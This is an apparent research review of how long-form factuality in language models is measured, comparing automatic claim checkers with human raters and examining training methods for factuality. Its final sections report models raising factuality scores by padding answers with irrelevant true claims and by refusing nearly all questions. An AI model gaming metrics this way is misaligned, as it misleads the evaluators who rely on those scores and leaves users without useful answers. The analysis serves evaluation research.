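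Chakrabarti (2026) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, which studied long answers by open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. After an unsupported claim, the next claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported in the smallest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models and 1.71 times as likely in the 8-billion-parameter version. The analysis excluded answers whose claims were all supported or all unsupported, but the remaining answers still differed in difficulty.

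The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because an effect can look weak as a correlation but strong as a ratio when errors are rare. If 9% of the claims in an answer are false, a correlation of 0.1 means that about 18% of claims that follow a false claim are false, compared with 8% of those that follow a true one. That ratio is more than two, larger than any of Chakrabarti's.

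The same issue affects Chakrabarti's claim that larger models are less reliable. On one set of prompts, the share of the smallest Qwen3 model's claims that were unsupported rose from about 63% at the start of an answer to roughly 72% at the end. The largest model's share rose from about 11% to roughly 28%. The relative increases were 14% for the smallest model and 153% for the largest, but in percentage points they were about 9 and 17, and the models between them rose by 15 to 23 points. The largest model was still far more accurate than the smallest at the end of an answer.

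Chakrabarti also used a stronger model's probabilities to help steer the models' word choices after an error, and the share of unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74%. The method kept the average disagreement between the two models fixed to isolate the effect of unstable word choices. But the stronger model still helped to rule out unlikely words, so its knowledge may explain some of the improvement.

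Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, collected 111 answers to SimpleQA questions in which one of three models had stated a wrong fact and then built on it. When they replaced the wrong fact with the right one and had the model continue, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%.

Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact prevented later errors about as often as correcting it did, so this is weaker evidence than it seems that the first error caused the others. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models also knew very few of these facts, since they answered only 2 of the 111 questions correctly when asked again in isolation.

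The fact a model has just stated clearly affects what it writes next, but in this experiment the truth of that fact didn't seem to matter. The way Sadi and colleagues selected answers may also explain some of the improvement. They picked answers in which the model had elaborated on an error, and almost all of these contained further errors, so a fresh continuation was likely to look better whatever came before it.

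### Newer models

No published study appears to have repeated SLAQ on the leading models of 2026. In the closest study, *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They first gave each model the passage leading up to a fact and had it complete the sentence or answer a question about the fact. They then asked short questions about the same fact without the passage, in both directions. For example, they asked where the band Oasis played their first gig and, in reverse, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

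The strongest models reproduced 95% to 98% of the facts when given the passage. Without the passage or extended reasoning, they failed to recall about a quarter to a third. Extended reasoning reduced the failures to 11% or 12%. Short questions may therefore underestimate what a model can write when the surrounding text helps it recall the source, the opposite of the pattern in SLAQ.

The size of the gap depends partly on the pass marks, because a model needed to succeed on only one of two prompts with the passage but on all four short questions without it. The passage was also a real article, whereas a model writing its own long answer has only its own text to help it recall the fact, and that text may contain mistakes.

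*Decomposed Prompting Does Not Fix Knowledge Gaps* (2026) compared models' answers to a whole question with their answers when the prompt broke it into steps. Larger models were more consistent across the two formats, but consistency reached only 59.7% on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

In *ListQA*, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran (2026) tested 34 models on questions that call for a list of three to ten items, such as the songs by one singer nominated for a particular award. Without extended reasoning, no model scored above 37% on a measure that penalises both missing and invented items. But they didn't ask for the items one at a time, so the low scores may be due as much to the facts being obscure as to the difficulty of producing a list.

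### When the model chooses the facts

SLAQ and *UNCLE* tell the model which facts to include. People more often just ask who someone was, so the model can leave out whatever it doesn't know. GPT-4o got 38.2% of SimpleQA questions right, but 94.5% of the claims in its 100-word biographies were supported. Much of that difference is because SimpleQA's questions are unusually hard, but GPT-4o could also choose what to put in the biographies.

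Two models that know equally many facts could therefore differ in the accuracy of their long answers, if one is better at sticking to what it knows. This difference is mostly hidden when the prompt lists the required facts. Researchers could measure it by letting each model write freely, turning its claims into short questions, and asking the same model those questions in separate prompts. Both formats would then cover the same facts, and the model would still choose which facts to include. Researchers would also need to ask about important facts the model left out, to see whether it knew them.

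## Automatic claim checkers used in place of human raters

Software produced most of the long-form scores in these experiments, as it does most published scores of this kind. Paying people to check a short biography cost about $4 in 2023, and developers want to test thousands of answers at a time. A checker that replaces people should at least rank models as careful raters would, and ideally find the same share of false claims.

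### Four ways to check one sentence

Suppose a model's biography of Ida Marlowe, the invented bridge engineer, includes the sentence "She designed the Aldmoor Bridge, which opened in 1938 and lies across the river like a ribbon," but the bridge opened in 1936.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced a checker that uses a language model to split each sentence into statements that each contain one piece of information. It would split "She designed the Aldmoor Bridge, which opened in 1938 and lies across the river like a ribbon" into "She designed the Aldmoor Bridge", "The Aldmoor Bridge opened in 1938" and "The Aldmoor Bridge lies across the river like a ribbon". It isn't clear from the first statement who "she" is, but this does little harm because FActScore checks every statement against the Wikipedia article about the person in the prompt. It retrieves a few passages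 from the article and asks a language model whether the statement is true or false.

SAFE, a checker from 2024, extracts statements with nearly the same prompt but searches Google for evidence. A query about an unnamed "she" would be useless, so SAFE has a language model rewrite each statement to name Marlowe and then decide whether the statement is relevant enough to check.

*VeriScore* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) combines extraction and rewriting in one step. Its extraction model is given each sentence along with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can name Marlowe as it extracts the claim. It also skips anything that evidence couldn't confirm or refute, such as the ribbon. VeriScore then uses each claim as a Google query, and a language model reads the titles and snippets of up to ten results. A claim counts as supported only if the results support every part of it and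 contradict none.

*FactBench* (Bayat, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a fourth checker, VERIFY. It sorts the contents of an answer into types, such as factual claims, instructions and disclaimers, and checks only the factual claims. It searches Google over five rounds, using the results to revise the query.

| Step | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore | VERIFY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Every statement | Every statement | Verifiable claims only | Everything, sorted by type |
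| Rewriting | None | Separate step | Part of extraction | Separate step |
| Relevance check | None | Yes | None | None |
| Evidence | Subject's Wikipedia article | Google | Google, one query per claim | Google, five rounds of queries |
| Verdicts | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported or not | Supported, unsupported or undecidable |

These choices change the score even when everyone agrees on the facts. FActScore would probably give the sentence about the bridge one out of three, since Wikipedia is unlikely to mention a ribbon. VeriScore would give it one out of two.

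Song and colleagues asked three people to compare the claims that VeriScore and SAFE extracted from 120 texts, and the raters preferred VeriScore's 93% of the time. SAFE had split one sentence about Longwood House, a Napoleonic museum, into four overlapping claims, starting with "Longwood House is a place." The instructions somewhat favoured VeriScore because they asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore's prompt is designed to produce.

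Automatic checking wasn't always much cheaper than using human raters. Song and colleagues spent $1,038 on commercial models to score 400 GPT-4o answers, or about $2.60 each. They then trained two small open models to do the same work at little cost.

### Precision, recall at K and F1 at K

Once a checker has labelled the claims, evaluators often combine factual precision and recall at K in a single number:

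F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

K is the target number of supported claims, and an answer that reaches or exceeds it gets a recall of 100%. Six of the ten claims in Marlowe's biography were supported, so its precision was 60%. If K is 6, its recall is 100% and its F1 is 75%. If K is 32, its recall is 19% and its F1 is 29%.

VeriScore sets K to the median number of claims in all the tested models' answers to that type of prompt, so a model's score depends on how many claims the other models made. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead describes K as the median number of supported claims, which is an easier target. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya and colleagues scored one model's biographies using values of K taken from different groups of models, and the model's F1 fell from 0.44 at K = 5 to 0.33 at K =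 29.

F1 at K also rewards length. Bang and colleagues report that in SAFE's original tests, Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision, 92.8%, but an F1 at 64 of only 73.5, compared with 95.0 for GPT-4 Turbo. Song and colleagues found that one version of GPT-3.5 scored 43.5 and another 56.0. They attribute the difference to length, as the first wrote about 9 sentences per answer and the second about 16.

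*VeriFact* (2025) instead measures recall against a list of required facts for each prompt, much as the FACTS image task does. This only works for prompts with a limited set of good answers, so the paper drops requests such as a list of the top ten restaurants in Tokyo.

Precision and the number of claims are more useful for predicting what raters find than F1 at K, which can fall either because an answer is wrong or because it is short. Precision still depends on how answers with no claims are scored. One of the models Amatya and colleagues tested had learned to give answers of a few words, and VeriScore often found no claims in them. The model's precision on general questions was 10% when they counted the answers without claims as zero and 78% when they left them out.

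### Comparisons with human labels

Min and colleagues had people check biographies of 183 people written by three systems from 2022 and 2023: InstructGPT, ChatGPT and Perplexity, which searches the web. Some annotators corrected the list of statements automatically extracted from each biography, and others compared each statement with Wikipedia. Two people labelled the same statements for a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of them, depending on the system.

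The researchers then tried several automatic versions. The table shows two of the best, one using a small Llama model with an additional statistical test and one using ChatGPT.

| Factual precision according to | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Llama-based checker | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| ChatGPT-based checker | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |

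Both versions of the checker rank the three systems correctly, though a random ranking would be correct one time in six. The paper's abstract gives an error rate of less than 2%, which can be reached only by using the Llama-based checker for the first two systems and a different one for Perplexity. Someone testing a new model wouldn't know which to choose, and using the same version throughout gives errors of up to 9.9 or 6.8 percentage points, depending on the version.

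The Llama-based checker was worse than the ChatGPT-based one at judging individual claims (item-level agreement), but its totals were more accurate (model-level agreement). Min and colleagues measured how well each checker spotted unsupported claims in ChatGPT's biographies, combining the share of its rejections that were right with the share of unsupported claims it caught. The ChatGPT-based checker scored 80% and the Llama-based one 71%. But most of the ChatGPT-based checker's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which pushed its totals up, while the Llama-based checker's mistakes roughly cancelled out.

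Min and colleagues also used both versions to score 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, and the two sets of scores correlated at 0.99. This correlation measures agreement between two checkers that extract claims the same way, and nobody checked the new biographies by hand.

SAFE's developers tested it on 16,011 claims from the biographies Min and colleagues used, and it agreed with the human labels 72% of the time. They then examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE correct in most of them. If those 100 were typical, the annotators mislabelled more than half of the disputed 28%, or more than 14% of all the claims.

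The people SAFE was compared with were freelance fact-checkers who had passed a two-hour test, though the result is often cited as a win over crowd workers. The annotators were told to judge claims against Wikipedia, while SAFE searched the web. If Wikipedia left out a true claim, an annotator who correctly marked it unsupported would look wrong. When Min and colleagues checked 30 claims about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, they found support for three elsewhere. The difference in sources probably explains only part of the disagreement between SAFE and the annotators, but the comparison doesn't show that SAFE judges better than people with the same evidence.

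To evaluate VERIFY, Bayat and colleagues had two annotators use Google to judge each of 4,467 statements from four models' answers. Among the checkers they compared, VERIFY's scores had the highest average correlation with the human judgments. They gave every checker the statements that VERIFY had extracted, so the comparison tests how well the checkers search and judge, not how well they extract statements. Those statements may also have suited VERIFY best.

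### Where checkers and people part ways

In *Verify with Caution*, Godbole and Jia (2025) tested the verdict step alone. They gave five checkers pairs of claims and documents from 11 human-labelled collections, divided into 14 datasets. Two of the best checkers, GPT-4 Turbo and a small open model called Bespoke-MiniCheck, averaged 76% and 77% accuracy, with supported and unsupported claims weighted equally. But they often flagged different claims. On 5 of the 14 datasets, they agreed on less than half of the claims that at least one of them rejected.

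Checkers with the same accuracy could also give very different estimates of the error rate. On a set of dialogue summaries, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the share of unsupported claims by 12 percentage points, and another checker overestimated it by 11. When Godbole and Jia instead counted summaries with at least one unsupported claim, the errors grew to 18 and 21 points. The direction of the error changed from dataset to dataset, so a user can't know whether a score on a new dataset is too high or too low.

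On average, GPT-4 Turbo misjudged 26% of pairs of systems and Bespoke-MiniCheck 20%, meaning that they either found a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels did show. These errors are less serious than they sound, because no checker ever found a significant difference in the opposite direction to one in the human labels. But the datasets included at most six systems each, with few claims per system, so most pairs were too close for the human labels to separate. The checkers are therefore largely untested on comparisons between leading models.

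The checkers' verdicts also depended on writing style. They tended to accept unsupported claims that reused the document's wording, catching only about half of them in summaries and long answers, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased the document heavily. Two equally accurate models could therefore get different scores because one copies more. On one set of news summaries, GPT-4 Turbo overstated the error rate of small models by 7.3 points and that of larger ones by only 0.8, which exaggerated the larger models' lead.

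More recent systems write research reports of several pages, which are harder to judge. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) studied a benchmark in which an LLM judge scores such reports on relevance, coverage of the necessary points and citation quality. Five people with advanced degrees, mostly in computer science, ranked reports from six systems by overall preference. Kendall's tau between the judge's scores and these preferences was 0.40 for the systems and 0.25 for individual reports.

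With six systems, unrelated rankings would match about that well roughly one time in five. The model-level figure also depends heavily on Elicit, whose reports the experts liked less than the judge did, and it rises to 0.70 when that system is excluded. Six other LLM setups gave similar results, so the choice of judge doesn't seem to be the problem. The experts agreed with each other on only 55% of pairs of reports, and the judge agreed with them on 52%.

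These correlations concern preference, so they don't measure how well software detects false claims. A follow-up experiment came closer by having the judge and the experts examine the same claims. They agreed 69% of the time on whether the citations fully supported a claim and 75% of the time on whether individual citations were relevant. The judge was usually more lenient. But it checked only whether the cited source supports the claim, and a source can support a false claim, as with GopherCite's quotations.

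### An audit of 300 claims

The most informative recent check of VeriScore is an October 2026 audit by Amatya and colleagues of the scores they had used to compare methods of training models for factuality. They took 300 claims, 50 from each of six versions of Llama 3.1 8B. Of these, 200 came from biographies and 100 from answers to general questions. Two of the researchers labelled the claims separately without seeing VeriScore's verdicts, and agreed that 24 weren't claims at all.

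| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| One annotator with the other | 78% | 0.50 |
| VeriScore with the first annotator | 80% | 0.58 |
| VeriScore with the second annotator | 75% | 0.49 |
| VeriScore with the annotators' shared label | 84% | 0.65 |

VeriScore agreed with each annotator about as well as the two annotators agreed with each other. The 84% is higher because it covers only the 203 claims that both annotators labeled the same way, and those were presumably easier.

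VeriScore was more reliable when it accepted a claim than when it rejected one. On these 203 claims, it was correct on 97% of those it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Both annotators thought the evidence supported the other 35% of the rejected claims.

This matters most when a checker rejects many claims. The untrained Llama model had a reported precision of 35% on biographies. If the audit's rates apply there, 97% of the accepted claims and 35% of the rejected ones are supported:

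0.35 × 0.97 + 0.65 × 0.35 = 0.57

The share of unsupported claims would then be 43% instead of 65%. The 43% is only an illustration. Judging from the published rates, the audit covered only about 80 rejected claims with a shared label, so sampling error alone puts the corrected precision anywhere from 50% to 64%. Amatya and colleagues also chose equal numbers of claims that were relevant and irrelevant to the prompt, and they mixed biographies with other answers, so a random sample of biography claims might give different rates.

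The annotators could use only the search results that VeriScore had retrieved, not their own knowledge or further searches. The audit therefore tests whether VeriScore labels claims correctly given those results, but not whether it retrieves the right evidence. If the search misses a page that confirms a true claim, VeriScore and both annotators will label the claim unsupported.

A checker's rejection rate is a poor estimate of how often a model says something false, because "unsupported" mostly means that the evidence neither confirmed nor contradicted the claim. In Song and colleagues' own test, people read the search results for 320 claims and found 176 supported, 9 contradicted and 135 inconclusive. The researchers then looked further into 15 of the inconclusive claims. Two were too vague to check. Reading the full web page confirmed one, and another search turned up weak evidence against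 one more. They couldn't settle the remaining 11. One claim was that Japanese people had encountered tigers as stuffed animals before the Meiji era, which may well be true, but nobody is likely to have written a web page that says so.

### Changing the evidence, the filter or the judge

Amatya and colleagues also re-scored the same biographies by checking each claim against the person's Wikipedia article instead of the web. The untrained model's precision fell from 35% to 14%, and two trained models that had scored slightly below it moved above it. Wikipedia supported only about two-fifths of the claims that web results had supported.

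*FactAlign* (2024) seems to show the opposite. It replaced Google with a Wikipedia search in SAFE, found correlations with the original of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones, and concluded that the change had very little impact. But the correlation can be high even if every score drops sharply, and counts of claims correlate partly because longer answers contain more of both kinds. Amatya and colleagues also searched only the article about the person in the prompt, a narrower source than all of Wikipedia.

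Relevance also had a large influence, because VeriScore gives credit for irrelevant claims. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model said it had no information about him and then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil. VeriScore accepted those claims. When Amatya and colleagues had a language model filter out irrelevant claims, precision fell by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 on general questions for the models that wrote long answers.

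In the audit, the filter was right about 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the true effect of padding is probably smaller than measured. SAFE's relevance check also removes relevant claims. When Song and colleagues applied it to 211 claims from five texts, it removed 11% of them, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in an answer to a question about beautiful castles.

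With the same settings, two runs of VeriScore on the same answers extracted identical lists of claims less than half of the time. Scores on short benchmarks also vary with the checker. When Amatya and colleagues regraded the TruthfulQA answers with an open model, gpt-oss-120b, instead of GPT-4o, up to a third of the grades changed, and the untrained model's accuracy rose from 42% to 47%. The two models that had done much worse than the rest still did. The new judge was more lenient with every model, which affects reported accuracy much more than ranking.

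### How the prompts change the score

A model can look much more reliable on some kinds of questions than on others, even when the same checker scores it. In Amatya and colleagues' tests, the untrained Llama model's precision was 35% on biographies and 62% on general questions.

Model rankings also change with the kind of prompt. Song and colleagues tested 16 models on six kinds of prompt, with 50 prompts of each. A small Mistral model with 7 billion parameters came eleventh on biographies but first, ahead of GPT-4o, on prompts that people had shared from their conversations with ChatGPT. With only 50 prompts of each kind, some of this is chance. F1 at K may also explain part of it, since K was only 11 for the shared conversations, so an answer needed just 11 supported claims for full recall.

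Some prompt sets are deliberately hard, such as FACTORY, whose prompts have been verified by people. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that leading models reach only about 40% precision on it, whereas Zhao and colleagues' checker gave GPT-4o 94.5% on 100-word biographies. Different checkers and models account for some of that gap, but the prompts must account for much of it. Hard prompts may lower precision both because models know less about obscure subjects and because checkers find less evidence about them.

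FactBench draws on real conversations but doesn't represent them. Bayat and colleagues started with 294,333 distinct prompts from a public collection of chats. They removed unusual prompts and those whose answers a web search couldn't verify, which left about 70,000, and then kept 4,200 that language models had rated as useful. From these they chose about 1,000 with the highest "hallucination score", based on VERIFY's verdicts on the answers in the original chats:

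(unsupported claims + half of the undecidable claims) / √(all checkable claims)

The square root makes longer answers score higher. An answer with ten checkable claims, of which two are unsupported and two undecidable, scores 3/√10, or 0.95. An answer twice as long with the same proportions scores 6/√20, or 1.34. FactBench therefore favours prompts that lead to long answers as well as those that lead to false ones.

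Choosing the prompts with the highest scores also favors prompts where VERIFY wrongly rejected many claims, and VERIFY may make the same mistakes when it scores new models on them. FactBench is still useful for finding models' weaknesses, but a precision of, say, 70% on it doesn't mean that 30% of the claims in ordinary conversations are unsupported.

Its 532 "hard" prompts got that label because users had put them to the strongest models in the collection, such as GPT-4. Models also did worse on these prompts than on the easier ones.

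Updating a prompt set can also change scores. Amatya and colleagues evaluated a published model on a newer version of LongFact, a set of prompts written by GPT-4, and its score differed by about 19 points from its score on the original version. Comparing a new model's score with one from an older paper could therefore be badly misleading, even if the benchmark and checker have the same names.

### Ranking models and estimating error rates

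The audit's rates show why ranking is easier. If a model has a reported precision of 35% and a corrected precision of 57%, VeriScore accepted about 60% of its supported claims and 2% of its unsupported ones. Suppose a second model has a true precision of 90% and VeriScore makes mistakes on it at the same rates. Its reported precision would be:

0.90 × 0.60 + 0.10 × 0.02 = 0.54

VeriScore correctly ranks the second model higher, 54% to 35%. But its score implies that 46% of that model's claims are unsupported, when the actual figure is 10%.

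The ranking is reliable only if the checker makes errors at similar rates for both models. If the second model wrote about more obscure subjects, and VeriScore rejected 65% of its supported claims instead of 40%, its reported precision would fall to 32% and it would rank last. The human validations showed no distortion this large, but the Llama-based version of FActScore reduced a 13-point gap between ChatGPT and Perplexity to 3 points.

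A checker can probably rank models that differ widely, if they answer the same prompts at similar length and the evaluators keep the checker, evidence source and K fixed. It's reasonable to distrust a lead of less than about ten points until people have checked some claims from both models. A checker alone therefore can't settle many comparisons between leading models, and a benchmark's correlation with a checker's scores may be little help in predicting which of two good models raters would find more accurate.

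Researchers need human labels for the particular models and prompts to estimate a checker's error rates. Godbole and Jia tested whether they could measure these rates on one model and use them to correct the scores of others, with the formula suggested earlier for human raters. Across four datasets, the correction halved the average error on one, from 14.4 points to 7.2, but increased it on the other three, in one case from 3.9 points to 15.3. The correction worked worst when they measured the error rates on the most accurate model, which had too few unsupported claims for a good estimate. Adjusting how much evidence the checker required before accepting a claim worked better, reducing the average error to between 1.9 and 6.0 points on all four datasets.

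It is safer to label some of each model's claims by hand, and researchers can use the checker's verdicts to choose which ones. Suppose VeriScore accepts 35% of a model's claims, and the audit's figures of 97% and 65% are typical. If people label 200 claims chosen at random, the margin of error on the corrected precision is about ±7 points. If they instead label 40 accepted claims and 160 rejected ones, and weight the results by how common each verdict is, the margin falls to about ±5 points. Labeling 200 claims at two minutes each takes less than seven hours per model.

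The labellers should search for evidence themselves instead of relying on the checker's results. They should also review the list of claims, because a correct verdict on a badly extracted claim is not useful. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes FastFact-Bench, a collection of 400 long answers with human labels for both claim extraction and verdicts. Developers can use it to find out which step a new checker gets wrong before they apply it to new models.

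## What training for factuality scores does to long answers

Developers use factuality scores to compare models and to train them. A score that predicts accuracy may stop predicting it once developers train models to raise the score.

Among ordinary models, knowing a lot leads to both a high SimpleQA score and an accurate biography. But training strengthens whatever behaviour raises the score, and learning new facts is rarely the quickest way to do that. In the invented biography of Ida Marlowe, cutting claims or adding padding raised factual precision without any new knowledge. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target, and it applies to human ratings too. When Wen and colleagues trained models to win people's approval, people accepted more wrong answers.

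### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that most benchmarks push models towards guessing. In pretraining, a model learns to imitate a huge body of text, but some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If 20% of the birthdays in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know" instead, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed give no credit for that answer.

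Suppose a model assigns a 30% probability to the claim that Marlowe's bridge opened in 1936. If a right answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, guessing has an expected score of 0.3 and declining scores 0, so guessing is better. It would still be better if the probability were only 1%. If a wrong answer loses L points, the expected score of a guess is 0.3 − 0.7L, which is negative once L exceeds 3/7, or about 0.43. With a one-point penalty, the expected score is −0.4.

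Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the prompt. For guessing to pay only when the model is more than a fraction t sure, the penalty must be t/(1 − t), which is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. (The paper lists 2 points for 75%, which doesn't fit its own formula.)

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, gives a real example. The company's o4-mini got 24% of SimpleQA questions right and 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined the rest. o4-mini ranks first on accuracy, but gpt-5-thinking-mini ranks first if each wrong answer loses more than about 0.04 points.

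In 2026 Kalai and colleagues published a revised version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, with an experiment on four leading models from late 2025. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice, compared its two answers, and declined to answer if they were inconsistent. The error rates in the table come from subtracting one published score from another, so they may be off by a point because of rounding.

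| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% to 61% | 28% to 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% to 42% | 44% to 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% to 36% | 47% to 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% to 34% | 30% to 20% |

The method removed far more wrong answers than right ones, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. It raised every model's score when each error carried a one-point penalty.

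Stating the stakes in the prompt wasn't enough to make the models cautious. When the prompt's rules were equivalent to a penalty of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the method, so they would have done better by declining every question.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) extends the argument about guessing to reward models, which score answers during training. If a reward model favours long, confident answers, training will push the language model towards detailed fabrications.

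The calculation shows which strategy earns the most points, but not that benchmarks cause the errors users see. Developers can choose to give up some accuracy, as OpenAI did with gpt-5-thinking-mini. Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely say how sure a model should be before it answers, so a test that states its penalty is less like ordinary use.

The incentive to guess also changes in long answers. In their theory, Kalai and colleagues count a long answer as an error if it contains any falsehood, though they note that it would be natural to consider how many. If the score is factual precision, adding a claim raises the expected score only if the claim is more likely to be true than the average claim already in the answer. A model that is 30% sure of the bridge's opening year should therefore state it on a quiz scored for accuracy, but leave it out of a biography that is already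 60% precise. Training on quiz accuracy could teach a model to state uncertain claims that training on long-form precision would teach it to omit.

### Five training methods on the same model

Amatya and colleagues tested five published methods in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (October 2026). All five first train a model to imitate example answers (supervised training), then use a reward or preferences to favour some of the model's answers over others.

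| Method | Training prompts | What the second stage favours |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Long-form | Answers with higher factual precision |
| FactAlign | Long-form | Answers whose F1 at 100 beats the model's own average, and supported sentences |
| KnowRL | Short questions | Right answers, then refusals, then wrong answers |
| FactGRPO | Long-form | A high share of supported claims, with a small bonus for relevance |
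| FAITH | Short questions | Answers or refusals that suit an estimate of what the model knows |

The original papers used different models, tests and judges. Amatya and colleagues instead applied every method to Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and ran the same tests on each version. GPT-4o graded the SimpleQA and TruthfulQA answers, and VeriScore checked about 490 biographies and 250 responses to general questions.

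| Version | SimpleQA right | SimpleQA declined | TruthfulQA right | Biography precision | Supported claims per biography |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 3.4% | 81.2% | 41.6% | 35.1% | 12.0 |
| FLAME | 3.2% | 85.1% | 42.4% | 33.8% | 10.6 |
| FactAlign | 3.2% | 81.3% | 43.5% | 34.3% | 11.7 |
| KnowRL | 3.2% | 82.2% | 40.3% | 28.1% | 11.3 |
| FactGRPO | 5.2% | 41.4% | 23.1% | 34.2% | 10.1 |
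| FAITH | 4.9% | 0.0% | 17.0% | 37.4% | 0.4 |

No method produced a substantial gain. On the short tests, none did significantly better than the untrained model. On the long tests there were two significant gains, both on biographies after a filter had removed irrelevant claims. One was in FAITH's precision, which was calculated from almost no claims. The other was a rise of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1 at K, which stopped being significant when the researchers raised K from 20 to 23.

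FAITH and FactGRPO got more SimpleQA questions right than the untrained model, but they also guessed much more, which plain accuracy rewards because it doesn't penalize wrong answers. The untrained model got 34 questions right and 154 wrong. FAITH answered all 1,000 and got 49 right and 951 wrong.

Across the six versions, biography precision correlates at 0.49 with SimpleQA accuracy and at −0.49 with TruthfulQA accuracy. These correlations come mostly from FAITH. Without it they are 0.26 and −0.11, and with so few versions neither figure means much. The versions' short-form scores would therefore have been almost no help in predicting how precise their biographies were.

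These results are weak evidence against the methods. The model was small, each method got one main training run, and the researchers trained a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. They trained FactGRPO for 400 steps, compared with about 3,700 in the original. In an earlier run without the relevance bonus, its precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on general questions, compared with published gains of about 20 points on each. Roughly a tenth of the training produced roughly a tenth of the gain, so the full amount might have produced much more.

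The supervised stage also caused most of the visible drop in scores. Before the second stage introduced the reward, FactGRPO's TruthfulQA accuracy had already fallen to 23.6% and KnowRL's biography precision to 27.0%. The example answers changed the format and length of the models' responses, and the second stage changed little after that.

Software produced all of these scores. People checked only the 300 claims in the audit, which are far too few to rank the versions.

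### How scores rose without better answers

KnowRL's developers also released a trained model of their own, based on a different 7-billion-parameter model. They reported that its SimpleQA score rose from 1.92 to 4.56, and Amatya and colleagues found a similar rise, from 2.00 to 5.71, on 500 questions. But this score leaves declined questions out of the denominator:

Before training: 9 right out of 449 attempted = 2.00%

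After training: 2 right out of 35 attempted = 5.71%

The share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 10.2% to 93.0%. Wrong answers fell from 440 to 33, which benefits anyone who would have believed them. But right answers also fell to two, too few to show that the model had become better at choosing which questions to attempt.

KnowRL's reward explains the refusals. A right answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. If the chance of being right is p, attempting an answer earns 2p − (1 − p) = 3p − 1 points on average, which is more than a refusal earns only when p is above two-thirds. A model that gets 2% of questions right should therefore refuse nearly all of them. Subtracting one point from each reward gives 1, 0 and −2, so KnowRL's reward creates the same incentive as Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme with a penalty of 2. Such a penalty can teach a model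 to refuse questions it would probably get wrong, but it doesn't teach the model the facts it lacks.

That caution didn't carry over to long answers in the common test. KnowRL's biographies averaged 29.8 claims, compared with 27.6 for the untrained model, and were less precise. The Llama version had not become much more cautious on SimpleQA either, so this is a poor test of whether caution can transfer.

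Padding an answer can raise its FactGRPO score. The main reward is the number of supported claims divided by one more than the total number of claims, and it doesn't depend on whether the claims answer the question. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, which introduced the method, describes asking an early version who Leon Wildes was. It replied that he was an immigration attorney, then listed facts about immigration law. In Amatya and colleagues' first run, the off-topic answer about garden designers scored 0.93 on the main reward. Marlowe's biography, which is mostly on topic, would score 6/11, or 0.55. The relevance bonus is at most 0.1, so it couldn't close that gap.

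The method's developers had seen the problem and compared several rewards. The table shows averages over six sets of prompts. The last column gives how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original model's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Preferred by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
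| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

GPT-4o preferred answers least often when they came from the version with the highest precision and the most supported claims. When the researchers read that version's answers, they found more general statements that were true but had little to do with the question. Adding the relevance bonus lowered precision by a few points and raised the preference rate above 50%. The researchers acknowledge that no people checked any of these answers.

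Amatya and colleagues found irrelevant supported claims in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, at the low end of the range for versions that wrote full answers. The highest rate was 46%. Their run therefore confirms that the reward favours padding, but it doesn't show that training added any. The developers' own comparison is better evidence that it did.

One remedy is to reward recall of required facts, which VeriFact measures in a similar way. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes both recall and precision in its definition of a good answer. True statements about immigration law would not raise recall if the question didn't require them, but they would still raise precision.

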